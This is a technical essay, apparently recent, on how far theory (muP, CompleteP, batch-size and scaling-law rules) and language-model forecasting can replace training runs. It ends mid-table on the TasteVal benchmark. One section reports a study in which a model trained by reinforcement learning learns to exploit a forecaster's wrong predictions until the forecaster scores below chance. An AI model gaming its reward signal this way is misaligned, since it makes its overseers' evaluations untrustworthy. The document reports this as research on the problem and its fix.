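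The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to ignore small effects. A researcher looking only for gains of at least σ can run each recipe 16 times instead of 63. But small gains add up. Twenty independent changes that each lower the loss by 0.3% would together lower it by nearly 6%, so a laboratory that ignored them all could fall behind.

No researcher, however skilled, can know which seed will be lucky without doing the training. When δ = σ, even someone who knew the exact average result of both recipes would correctly predict the winner of a single comparison only 76% of the time. But choosing a recipe requires only the averages, and the formula gives the number of runs needed to measure the difference between them. A theorist who could calculate that difference from the equations and the data would need runs only to check the theory.

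## When has theory replaced tuning?

Theorists have worked out a few settings in advance, mostly ones that depend more on a network's size than on its data. The oldest example is the size of the initial random weights.

### Starting weights

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The number n is the unit's *fan-in*. Before training, the weights are random numbers with mean zero and variance v. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so on average y² is nv times as large as x². The signal keeps its size from layer to layer only if v = 1/n.

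Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since y is equally likely to be positive or negative, this halves its average square. The variance of the weights therefore has to be 2/n.

Small errors in v, the variance of the initial weights, compound in a deep network. With 50 ReLU layers of width n and v = 1/n, the mean square of the activations halves at each layer and ends at less than a quadrillionth of its original size. To keep it within a factor of ten of that size, v must be within about 5% of 2/n. A researcher who searched a 10,000-fold range of variances on a logarithmic scale would find that only about 1% of the range worked, and would have to search again at every new width. The algebra makes that search unnecessary. Batch normalisation and similar layers have since made networks less sensitive to the choice of v.

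### Why the best learning rate changes with width

The learning rate is harder to derive, because training changes the weights in ways that depend on the inputs. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the theory to cover these changes with the *maximal update parametrisation*, or muP, a set of rules for adjusting settings as a network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) turned these rules into a method for tuning large models.

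Before training, a unit in a network of width n adds up n random terms, which partly cancel, so their sum grows as √n. A training step moves each weight in a direction related to its input, so the changes mostly add up and their sum grows as n. Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. One step can therefore change a unit's output by about nη. With η = 0.001 and inputs of about 1, that is about 0.26 at a width of 256 and 4 at a width of 4,096, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network can make training fail in the wide one.

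In one test on small images, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Lowering the rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem. The effect of a given learning rate doesn't grow with width for the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, so a rate low enough for the other layers leaves them almost untrained. muP therefore has a separate rule for each kind of weight. In one version for Adam, the settings change with the width n as follows.

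| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate | Multiplier on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | constant | constant | 1 |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Output | constant | constant | 1/n |

The usual settings give the hidden layers the same initial variance as muP does, but they use one learning rate for every layer and no 1/n multiplier. muP also changes how a transformer scales comparisons between tokens, for the same reason.

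With these rules, a training step should change every layer by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's width. As the network gets wider, the curve of loss against learning rate then approaches a fixed shape, and the learning rate that gives the lowest loss stays the same.

Yang and Hu's team gives a simpler analogy. Suppose a researcher adds up n random numbers and multiplies the sum by a constant c. If the best c for 100 numbers is 0.1, the best c for 10,000 numbers is 0.01, because the sum is typically ten times larger. The best value of c√n is 1 in both cases, so a researcher who tunes c√n instead of c needs to tune only once.

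### Tuning a large model through a small one

The largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Yang and colleagues reduced its width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy model with about 40 million parameters. They trained the proxy 467 times with random combinations of the learning rate, the initial scale and several other settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. They trained the full model on 300 billion.

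Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost this share of the full model's pretraining:

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.07.

The full model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a second model trained with GPT-3's original settings. It also performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. But the second model mistakenly represented token positions differently, and it trained with 16-bit numbers, while the full model needed 32-bit ones because its training kept failing. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with tuning.

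A smaller test on translation was fairer. With the same compute, the team could try either five settings on a model with 40 million parameters or 64 settings on one with 4 million. They repeated each search 25 times. The larger model's median translation score was 35.33 with settings found on the small model and 35.00 with settings found by tuning it directly. At the 25th percentile the gap was much larger, 35.27 against 33.62, so the main benefit was protection against an unlucky search. When the team copied settings from the small model without muP's rules, training failed.

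Suppose a researcher wants to try 200 settings for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Trying them directly would take 200 full pretraining runs. Trying them on the proxy, with 4 billion tokens each, would take 1.6% of the compute of one full run, or about 12,600 times less than trying them directly. The smaller model accounts for a factor of 168 and the shorter training for a factor of 75. The theory covers only the change in width. For shorter training, the team relied on experiments showing that the best settings stayed roughly the same.

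The real saving is smaller than the calculation suggests, because in practice nobody would train the large model 200 times. A team without muP would do a little tuning at several sizes and accept worse settings. The team using muP still ran 467 experiments, though each one needed little compute. muP also only gives a rule for how the learning rate should change with width, so a researcher still has to find a good value at one width by experiment.

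The search takes a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow, because the proxy can stay the same size. For a target with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the same search would use 0.07% of pretraining compute instead of 7%.

Researchers can also use the rules in reverse, to translate a large model's settings to a small one. In a separate project, training kept breaking down partway through for a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers translated its settings to a 100-million-parameter model, which failed in the same way, and they fixed the problem by retuning the small model. Researchers can therefore use small experiments to study some failures that seem to need a large one, if the failures come from settings that muP covers. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout, generally don't transfer, because the right values depend on the amount of data.

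### Deeper networks

muP was derived for changes in width, and depth needs its own rule. A transformer is a stack of L blocks, each of which adds its result to a running signal h:

h_next = h + L^(−α) × F(h).

The factor L^(−α) stops the signal from growing out of control in deep networks. Theorists had narrowed α to between 0.5 and 1 but disagreed about the best value. One group argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth at any α, and that 0.5 worked best. Another found that very deep networks learned better with an α of 1.

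In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to compare the two values. With α = 1, the best learning rate and initial scale stayed nearly the same from 2 to 128 layers. With α = 0.5 or ordinary muP, they changed with depth. The team calls the rule with α = 1 *CompleteP*. At 1.5 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), it used 11.8% less training compute than muP for models of the best shape, and 34.4% less for very deep models with 179 layers.

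Their explanation uses a block that multiplies its input by two weights. When training changes both weights, part of the effect comes from each change alone and part from the two changes together. The ratio of the second part to the first scales as L^(α−1), where L is the number of layers. With α = 0.5, the ratio falls from about 0.7 at 2 layers to 0.1 at 100, so the best settings for a shallow model depend on an interaction that has almost disappeared in a deep one. With α = 1, the ratio is the same at every depth.

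This explanation is plausible, but the team presents it as a heuristic. Reasoning narrowed the choice to two good candidates, and the training runs settled the disagreement.

The new rule, CompleteP, also changed how older experiments should be interpreted. Since 2020, many developers had made their models about 100 times as wide as they were deep because tests suggested that this ratio was best. But those tests put deep models at a disadvantage by not adjusting the settings properly for depth. With CompleteP, a model only about 12 times as wide as it was deep came within 1% of the best loss.

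### Batch size

Each training step averages the gradient over a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond some size the extra accuracy is hardly worth the extra computation. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate that size from the gradients.

If G is the true gradient and S is the variance of the gradient from a single example, then a batch of B examples gives a gradient whose average squared length is

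|G|² + S/B.

Measuring this average at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, S and |G|². If the average is 1,001 for single examples and 16.625 for batches of 64, then S is 1,000 and |G|² is 1. The ratio S/|G|², here 1,000, is the *gradient noise scale*.

The noise scale estimates the *critical batch size*, at which training needs about twice the minimum amount of data and twice the minimum number of steps. The estimate had the right order of magnitude across tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to more than 10 million. Searching that whole range would take about 19 doublings of the batch size. If the estimate is within a factor of ten either way, the search takes about seven.

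The remaining error still matters because, in the simplest version of the model, a batch ten times the critical size needs 11 times the minimum data. The right size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size grew while a billion-parameter language model was training, which fits the earlier prediction that the noise scale can vary a lot over a run.

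### When muP's assumptions fail

Many developers now use muP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models with published recipes based on muP, and notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. But the paper reports that muP's main assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training.

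muP assumes that the effects of the weights partly cancel while the effects of each update add up. An update that changes the weights by 1% should then change a layer's output by much more than 1%, and the difference should grow as √n. In the language models that Kosson and colleagues trained, this was true at first. Soon, however, a 1% change in the weights produced roughly a 1% change in the output at every width. From then on, muP's lower learning rate would make wide networks learn too slowly.

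The derivation assumes that a network's width is much larger than its batch size. In these experiments, each batch had about a million tokens, while the layers had at most a few thousand inputs. With batches this large, the update that changes one example's output also reflects many other examples. If the examples were unrelated, the combined effect of the others on that output would be about √(B/n) times the example's own effect, where B is the batch size in tokens and n is the width. For a width of 2,048, that is roughly 23 times.

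muP works anyway because of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the weights eventually reach a size at which this shrinkage balances the growth from updates. The size of an update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay setting.

For a network 16 times as wide, muP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative updates end up four times too small. If the researcher also multiplies λ by 16, the relative updates end up the same as in the narrow network. Several teams had already found by experiment that muP transfers learning rates well only with the second approach, called independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues explained why.

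On this account, muP's lower learning rate helps mainly by making the first updates smaller, as a longer warmup would. To test this, the team replaced muP's scaling with an extra warmup in which the learning rate rose exponentially. Learning rates still transferred well, although the extra warmup sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Stretching the ordinary warmup over half of training didn't work as well.

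muP saved a lot of compute even though its derivation doesn't hold for most of a typical training run. A researcher who had trusted the derivation and skipped the experiments could have chosen the wrong weight decay. An AI researcher that is very good at mathematics might make the same mistake if it doesn't check whether its assumptions hold in a real run.

### Fitting a rule instead of deriving one

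Developers can also choose a setting without deriving a rule for it, by tuning it at several small sizes, fitting a power law to the best values and extrapolating to larger ones. Even Dey and colleagues, who derived their other rules, chose their batch sizes this way.

Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 for a model with 10 million parameters and 0.002 for one with 80 million. It halves each time the model becomes eight times larger, so the fitted law predicts 0.0005 at about 5 billion parameters. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, and this law matches muP's 1/n rule, where n is the width. muP gives the exponent without tuning at a second size. But the fitted law also includes effects that the theory leaves out, such as weight decay or longer training, as long as they follow the same trend in larger models.

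A fitted law can also be badly wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to estimate how developers should divide extra compute between larger models and more training text. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. The amount of text should then grow only as C^0.27, so that the product of the two grows in proportion to C.

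In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments suggested that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A hundredfold increase in compute would then call for ten times as many of each, whereas Kaplan's law gives 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. A developer who started at 20 tokens per parameter and followed Kaplan's law through a thousandfold increase in compute would end with fewer than one token per parameter, and the model would be much too large for its training data.

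*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embeddings and studied small models, in which embeddings make up a large share of the total. For models that are 100 times as wide as they are deep, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a thousandfold increase in the non-embedding parameters, from a million to a billion, raises the total only about a hundredfold, from about 11 million to 1.1 billion.

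To test this explanation, the 2024 paper used Chinchilla's formula to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When it left out the embeddings, as Kaplan's team had, the simulated data gave an exponent close to 0.73. More runs of the same kind would only have confirmed Kaplan's result, because the error came from how the team counted parameters.

The main result of the 2024 paper came from simulation rather than new training runs, so reasoning did replace experiments here. But the simulation needed Chinchilla's formula, which came from training many models. A careful theorist in 2020 might have noticed that leaving out the embeddings could distort the trend in small models, but would have had trouble working out by how much.

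Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. When fitted to a limited set of runs, the new formula had about a sixth of the error of Chinchilla's far outside the data. When fitted to the full set, the two did almost equally well.

### What the successes have in common

The rules for starting weights, learning rates and batch sizes all describe sums or averages of many small parts. These sums and averages become more predictable as the number of parts grows. The theorists also knew the exact equations and needed only a few facts about the data. None of these rules helps a researcher decide which web pages to train on, or which of 20 new architectures is worth trying.

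Even the success of muP isn't fully understood. A proxy is useful only if it is wide enough for the best learning rate to have settled, but narrow enough that its loss is still much worse than the large model's. If the losses were close, there would be no reason to train the large model. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that such widths exist, but they call why they exist a theoretical puzzle.

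Checking the theory also took many runs. Besides the 467 for GPT-3, the team trained 256 small models to choose settings for BERT. The main translation comparison took another 1,725 if each repeated search used new runs. On that assumption, the three tests took more than 2,400 runs, not counting those that first showed how the best settings change with width. Most were small, however, and other developers can use the rules without repeating them, so the field as a whole could save far more than the team did.

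Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and patterns that recur across different systems. Like the physics of gases, the theory would predict overall quantities without tracking every part.

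Their best argument is that researchers know the rules of training and can record every weight at every step. But the parts interact in complicated ways, and nobody has found a simple description of real training data.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning and help researchers design datasets. They acknowledge that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. They are theorists describing their own field, so they may be too optimistic. The record so far makes the goal of reducing tuning much more believable than the goal of helping to design datasets.

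Amdahl's law also limits how much compute better theories of tuning could save on their own. If a fifth of a developer's experimental compute goes to tuning, eliminating tuning would still leave the other four fifths, including the experiments on data and new architectures.

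## Can current models predict a result before the run?

Theory covers only a few of the choices a researcher makes, but a researcher can guess an experiment's result without it. In 2026 several teams tested language models' guesses against the results of real training runs.

### Guessing the effect of 269 ideas

The most direct test is *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, the source of the earlier figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The team took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past data science competitions, including recognising dog breeds in photographs and estimating taxi fares. For each task, the team started with a working program that would have placed near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. Three models proposed changes to that program, wrote the code and ran the training. The team asked for half of the changes to be ones that would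 lower the score but that a competent researcher might still suggest in good faith. This produced 288 changes, of which 269 remained after the team removed failed runs and unusable predictions.

Five models then read the program, its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score. R² is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual changes, so it is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. The slope is how much the predicted change grew, on average, for each unit of actual change.

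| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of about 1.2 on average. Any imperfect forecaster will do this, because it can't tell which ideas will have extreme results, so it doesn't show that the models were too cautious. Somebody choosing between ideas needs to know how large a change to expect after seeing the prediction. The last column shows this, calculated as R² divided by the slope. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were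 slightly too extreme.

The accuracy of predictions varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments but 0.39 for the dog breed task. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks. To worsen performance on the dog breed task, Astra suggested making one penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that performance would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. A developer therefore can't assume a model's average accuracy will hold for a new problem.

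These were also small problems. The team stopped every run after 15 minutes, and none of the runs trained a large language model. They also ran each idea only once, which left some noise in the results. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether an experienced researcher would have done better. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had set an easier task, choosing which of two research ideas would score higher. Models trained on the outcomes of past ideas have done best on that kind of task.

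### One run instead of five or six

An R² of 0.49 can still save a lot of compute. Most research agents run every idea they want to compare. Suppose an agent has 16 ideas for the same program and can afford to run only one. If the ideas' effects and the predictions both follow bell curves, the expected gain of the top-ranked idea is

gain = r × m(n),

where r is the correlation between predictions and results, n is the number of ideas, and m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The correlation is √0.49 = 0.7 and m(16) is about 1.77, so the top-ranked idea is about 1.24 standard deviations better than the average idea. An agent that ran randomly chosen ideas and kept the best would expect 1.16 from five runs and 1.27 from six. The prediction therefore lets one run do the work of five or six.

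Running a shortlist works better than trusting a single prediction. By my calculation, if an agent ran the three top-ranked ideas of the 16, the best would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, roughly the same as the best of 11 random ideas. Running all 16 would give 1.77.

Only the three strongest models chose better ideas when they reasoned more. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. By the same formula, its top choice at the lowest setting would be about 1.04 standard deviations above the average idea, the same as the best of four random ideas. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 gained almost nothing from extra reasoning. Seeing the code as well as the description of the idea also helped only the three strongest models.

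The calculation assumes that the 16 ideas are independent and as varied as the ones in the test. Real ideas would probably vary less, because the team deliberately asked for bad ones, and bad ideas are easier to tell from good ones than good ideas are from slightly better ones. If a real list had half the spread and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.7 to about 0.44. The top-ranked idea would then average only 0.78 of the new, smaller standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the best of three random ideas.

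### Past results helped more than longer reasoning

The models in that test had no record of earlier experiments on the same program. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such records help. They collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings. The experiments had taken a total of 171,862 H100 hours. Six settings involved pretraining small language models. The other three involved teaching a model mathematics, using reinforcement learning to train a model to write code, and making a model generate text faster.

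The team gave Opus 5, an Anthropic model, a description of a setting and a proposed change, and asked it to predict the gain. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the experiments in exactly the right order and 0 when the order is no better than random.

In a test on a model called OLMo3-100M, raising Opus 5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest without giving it past records increased the rank correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Keeping the lowest setting and adding the results of 320 earlier experiments increased it to 0.892. In a comparison of 13 language models as forecasters, the weakest with the records (0.638) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.621).

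This is good evidence that these forecasters mainly lacked information rather than time to think. But they scored 0.648 without any records from the setting, which is far better than chance, so they could apply a good deal of what they had learned in training. The comparison also covers one small model, for which the team had an unusually large number of closely related results.

Records from other settings helped too, though less. Across five pretraining settings, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with records from the other four. In two of the five settings, the improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance.

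Old results can also mislead. One proposed experiment in Nanochat, one of the five settings, was a variant of the Muon optimiser, which the reference recipe already used. A simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past changes predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of loss), because such changes had usually helped in the other settings. The variant made the loss 0.036 worse, close to the 0.035 that Opus 5 had predicted without any records. A forecaster has to understand why a change helped to know whether it will help again, and language models did this much better than the lookup method.

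Better predictions also led to better choices. When the forecaster could pick three experiments out of 16, having records from the same setting reduced the gap between its best pick and the best available experiment by 58% on average. For OLMo3-100M, the gap fell from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte. That reduction of 0.0021 is less than half the standard deviation between repeated runs of the reference recipe (about 0.0054), so it is too small to notice in a single comparison, though it adds up over many choices.

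Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer project, using results they had already measured. In each of eight rounds, the forecaster received 16 new ideas, picked three to run and was given their results. Compared with starting with no records, the best gain it found was 15.8% larger when it started with 244 records from the same setting and 11.6% larger when it started with 244 records from other settings.

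### Who paid for the records?

The 24 runs don't include the experiments that produced the 244 starting records. OLMo3-100M experiments took an average of about 18 H100 hours each. At that rate, the 24 runs would take about 430 hours and the starting records about 4,400. A team that had to produce the records just for this project would use more than ten times as much compute on them as on the 24 runs.

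The records become worthwhile when researchers reuse them. Suppose a set of 244 records halves the number of runs each later project needs, from 48 to 24. If every run costs the same, the savings cover the cost of the records after about ten projects. Most companies already have such records from earlier work, so the extra cost may be close to zero if they saved the results, including those from failed experiments. Predicting results costs much less than running experiments. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 16 ideas costs about $6.30, compared with $127 for a typical experiment.

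So knowledge does reduce the number of experiments needed, but much of it came from other experiments. This supports the earlier reply that research taste has to come from somewhere. A company with a large archive of results could therefore appear to have better researchers than a rival when it only has better records. A fair comparison of researchers would have to give them the same past results.

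### Training a model to predict

A forecaster can also be trained on an archive of past results, rather than shown a few hundred of them each time. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run for 17 MLE-bench tasks. Given a program and a description of its data, the model predicts what the program will print when run, including error messages, training logs and the final score.

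On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the small model's predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without such training. Part of this advantage came from familiarity with the tasks. On three tasks missing from its training data, the small model matched 53.3% of outputs, compared with 42.1% for the best larger model.

Ko and colleagues then let an agent skip some of its runs. The small model also estimated how likely its prediction was to be right. When this confidence was high enough, the agent used the predicted output instead of a real one to improve or repair the program. Otherwise, it ran the program. The agent also ran any program with a new best predicted score, so its final answer never relied on a prediction. Across five versions of the agent, skipping runs saved 30–40% of the time spent on real runs, with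 no clear loss of quality.

Many of the correct predictions were about bugs, since about 59% of the programs in the training data had crashed or run out of time. The model predicted every crash caused by a syntax error, which is visible in the code. But predicting a crash saves less compute than predicting the result of a program that would run to the end, because a program with a bug usually crashes within seconds. The model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, and each of those uses the full time limit.

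### What happens when a model learns to please the forecaster

A model's predictions can also help train another model to propose better ideas. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to propose improvements to language models. This training needs scores for tens of thousands of proposals. Testing 25,600 proposals in real experiments, at 45 chip-hours per run, would take 1,152,000 chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. The team instead scored proposals using predictions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which was given the results of 100 real experiments.

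At first these predictions were useful. Given two of the trained model's proposals, GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted which would do better 72% of the time. But the model was learning to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol predicted would do well, including those it was wrong about. By the end of training, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy had fallen to 37%, which is worse than chance. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that a change to Nanochat's optimiser would help, and the share of Nanochat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%.

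To fix this, at several points during training the team ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its records. Its accuracy then never fell below 61%, and the share of proposals with the harmful optimiser change dropped to 8%. With the same total of 200 real runs, testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 0.017 bits per byte on new problems, compared with 0.011 for testing random proposals. The highest-rated proposals were more informative because they were the ones the model was about to learn from.

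These results also expose a weakness in the example of the 16 ideas. An agent that keeps searching for ideas with high predictions will increasingly find ones whose predictions are wrong, and the correlation of 0.7 will then no longer apply. The formula doesn't account for this, so in it a longer list always raises the expected gain of the top-ranked idea, from 1.24 standard deviations with 16 ideas to about 2.3 with 1,000. Only real runs can show that the correlation no longer holds.

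Even with the extra runs, about 39% of the trained model's proposals for ordinary language models made them worse. The model still used far fewer experiments than direct training would have needed. Lin and colleagues were able to replace most of the runs with predictions only because they kept checking the predictions that mattered most.

### Stopping a run early

Somebody who can't predict a result in advance may be able to predict it soon after the run starts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They used 682 real runs and measured skill as

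skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value).

Forecast skill is 0 when the forecast is no better than assuming nothing will change, and 1 when the forecast is perfect.

Opus 5 reached 0.70 on pretraining. A curve-fitting program given only the numbers reached 0.66, so most of the information was already in the shape of the curve. Reinforcement learning was much harder to predict because the reward fluctuates from step to step. The best model reached 0.43, while the best curve-fitter in the main comparison reached 0.13. The team also trained small models on thousands of public runs. They matched the best large models on loss curves, but on reinforcement learning they did worse than repeating the last value, and adding more public runs made them worse still.

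Runs that eventually failed were also hard to spot. Shortly before a failure, the best models could tell a failing run from a healthy one about three times in four. With one false alarm for every five healthy runs, they caught fewer than half of the failures.

As in Wang and colleagues' study, seeing related results helped models more than extra effort did. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol three similar past runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. Letting models run code and search the literature as agents improved their skill by at most 0.11 and multiplied the cost by 2 to 18.

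In one test, models had to predict the effect of a change made after the part of the training curve they could see. Researchers trained 72 small models and froze the embeddings partway through training in half of them. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, with different seeds and settings. A forecaster that understood this one change would get every pair right, so the result is weak evidence that models can predict the effects of other changes.

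Early forecasts can save compute when a researcher needs only the best of several runs. If the researcher starts n runs, stops them all after 20% and finishes only the most promising one, this takes 0.2 + 0.8/n of the compute needed to finish them all, or 28% for ten runs. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs this way, with GPT-5.6 Sol picking one run from each group. On average, the picked run's final loss was within 1% of the group's best, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst final losses. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, choosing by the model's forecasts was no better than keeping whichever run was ahead.

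### When can a prediction replace a run?

It depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the prediction is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong prediction, and C the cost of a run that would settle the question. Skipping the run makes sense if

q × L < C.

On average, 18% of Opus 5.5's predictions of direction were wrong. At that error rate, a researcher should skip a run only if a mistake would cost less than about 5.6 times as much as the run. At a 1% error rate, the limit is 100 times the cost of the run.

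By this rule, predictions can already replace many of the small runs in an agent's search, because a wrong prediction wastes a step or two and the agent can check its final answer by running it. Predictions can also replace runs that repeat a familiar change in a familiar setting, where a forecaster with good records is often nearly certain of the result.

Current models' predictions can't yet replace the run that confirms an improvement before a developer adopts it. Suppose a developer adopted ten untested changes that Opus 5.5 expected to help. If each had an independent 82% chance of helping, about two of the ten would do harm, and the chance that all ten helped would be only 14%. When an untested change goes into a final training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the loss from a wrong prediction (L) is thousands of times larger than the cost of a small experiment. In this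 case, predictions are useful for deciding which experiments to run first.

Predictions are also likely to be weakest for the experiments that use the most compute. In Wang and colleagues' collection, an experiment in the reinforcement learning setting took about 407 H100 hours, 23 times as many as one with OLMo3-100M. The forecaster had only 34 past results to learn from in that setting, and its rank correlation reached just 0.62. Skipping one of these runs would save the most compute, but there are few past results to predict them from because each run takes so much compute.

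## Do better AI researchers reach the same result with less compute?

If good judgement can replace experiments, a better researcher should reach a given score with less experimental compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this directly on 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed an estimated 2.3 times less compute than the experts. The earlier calculation of how much compute a more skilled researcher could save used this factor.

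### Judgement without the coding

A good programmer can get more out of a chip than a poor one without having better ideas. To remove that advantage, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes each experiment in words and never writes or sees the code. The Coder, always an older Anthropic model called Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model, and it must not suggest what to try next. Another model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

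The eight tasks resemble parts of AI development, such as choosing training text, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, and predicting people's preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published an example task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. The raw text has about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide whether giving each language an equal share is worth repeating the Zulu text almost five times.

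Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so thinking while the chip is idle uses up only the overall limit. After each experiment the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a separate set that the Researcher never sees.

The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model attempted each task six times, and its result is the average of those attempts. This favours the experts, because it compares a model's average attempt with the best of about three human attempts.

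### Forty hours against twenty

Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts at a score that both reached, which is the lower of the two final scores:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to that score / model's hours to that score.

They rescale scores so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's final solution gets 1. In their example, the expert reaches 1 after the full 40 hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, because it matched the expert with half the compute. Its *performance multiplier*, which compares only the final scores, is 1.5.

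The calculation also works for a model that never catches up to the expert. If a model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert reached 0.6 after 8 hours, the model's multiplier is 8/40 = 0.2.

Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across tasks using the geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 2. They also needed a way to compare models far above or below the experts. Because the multiplier measures only how soon a model passes the expert's best score, they compare the newest models with the best runs of Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units. For example, if Opus 5.0's best runs were four times as efficient as the experts and a newer model's multiplier against those runs was 0.6, its multiplier against the experts would be 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The conversion factor varied up to ninefold between tasks, so the figure of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is an estimate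 rather than a direct measurement.

The table gives the results for nine of the models at high or maximum reasoning settings, where they have one.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
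| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
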